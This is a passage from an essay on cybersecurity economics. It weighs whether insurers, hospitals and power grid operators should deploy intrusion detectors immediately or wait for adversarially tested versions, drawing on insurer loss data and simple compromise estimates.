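Insurers have a better reason than any single buyer to care whether detectors resist evasion, because one bypass could produce hundreds of claims at once. Guy Carpenter's *Small Businesses and the New Frontier of Cyber Catastrophe Modeling* (2024) estimated the size of losses expected only once in 250 years. Taking account of EDR and stronger log-in checks reduced the estimate by 17%. This figure comes from a model rather than real disasters, but it suggests that insurers should not expect these controls to remove most of the risk of a mass failure. Insurers could ask vendors for adversarial test results and charge lower premiums to customers whose detectors do well.

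### Hospitals and power grids

A hospital's main danger is probably ordinary ransomware. According to the insurer At-Bay, the Akira group chose victims by whether they had a particular brand of remote access device, rather than by industry. At-Bay's healthcare ransomware claims averaged $675,000, compared with $508,000 overall. These figures include lost revenue and repairs but not the harm to patients whose operations are delayed.

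If *a* is 0.05, waiting leads to about 18 compromises over two years at the hospital in the example, and releasing now and updating leads to about seven. The hospital should install the detector at once, get the vendor's commitment to a test in writing, and keep its offline backups and paper procedures. The choice is closer for medical equipment that cannot receive updates. If such equipment will be in use for ten years, installing the detector at once and waiting for the tested version both lead to about 45 compromises. Over 20 years, waiting is better, with about 79 compromises instead of 90.

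Research on hospitals shows how misleading a simple comparison would be. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which American hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Another study separated investment made before a breach from investment made after it, and found that hospitals that invested beforehand were less likely to be breached later.

A power company's office network is much like a hospital's, but the network that controls its substations is more likely to face patient, well-funded attackers. Its equipment also stays in service for decades, and a blackout harms people who had no say in the choice of detector. If half the attacks are adapted and staff come to rely on the detector, waiting is better once an adapted intrusion does five times as much damage as an ordinary one. A regional blackout could easily do more damage than that.

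After buying a new detector, the company might also feel safe enough to connect a control network that it had kept isolated. Suppose only five attacks a year reached the isolated network, and half succeeded. Connecting it exposes it to all 100, and even with the detector at *a* = 0.1, 6.5 succeed instead of 2.5, so connecting the network leaves the company worse off even though the detector works as intended.

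Security certificates may not show whether a grid operator is ready. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian operators which found that ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used security management certificate, had mixed effects on technical security. An operator buying a detector needs to have it tested by people who know how the control network works.

Waiting for that test makes sense only if the network stays isolated in the meantime. If the network is already connected and has no other monitoring, the operator would do better to install the untested detector in alert-only mode and leave every other control in place.
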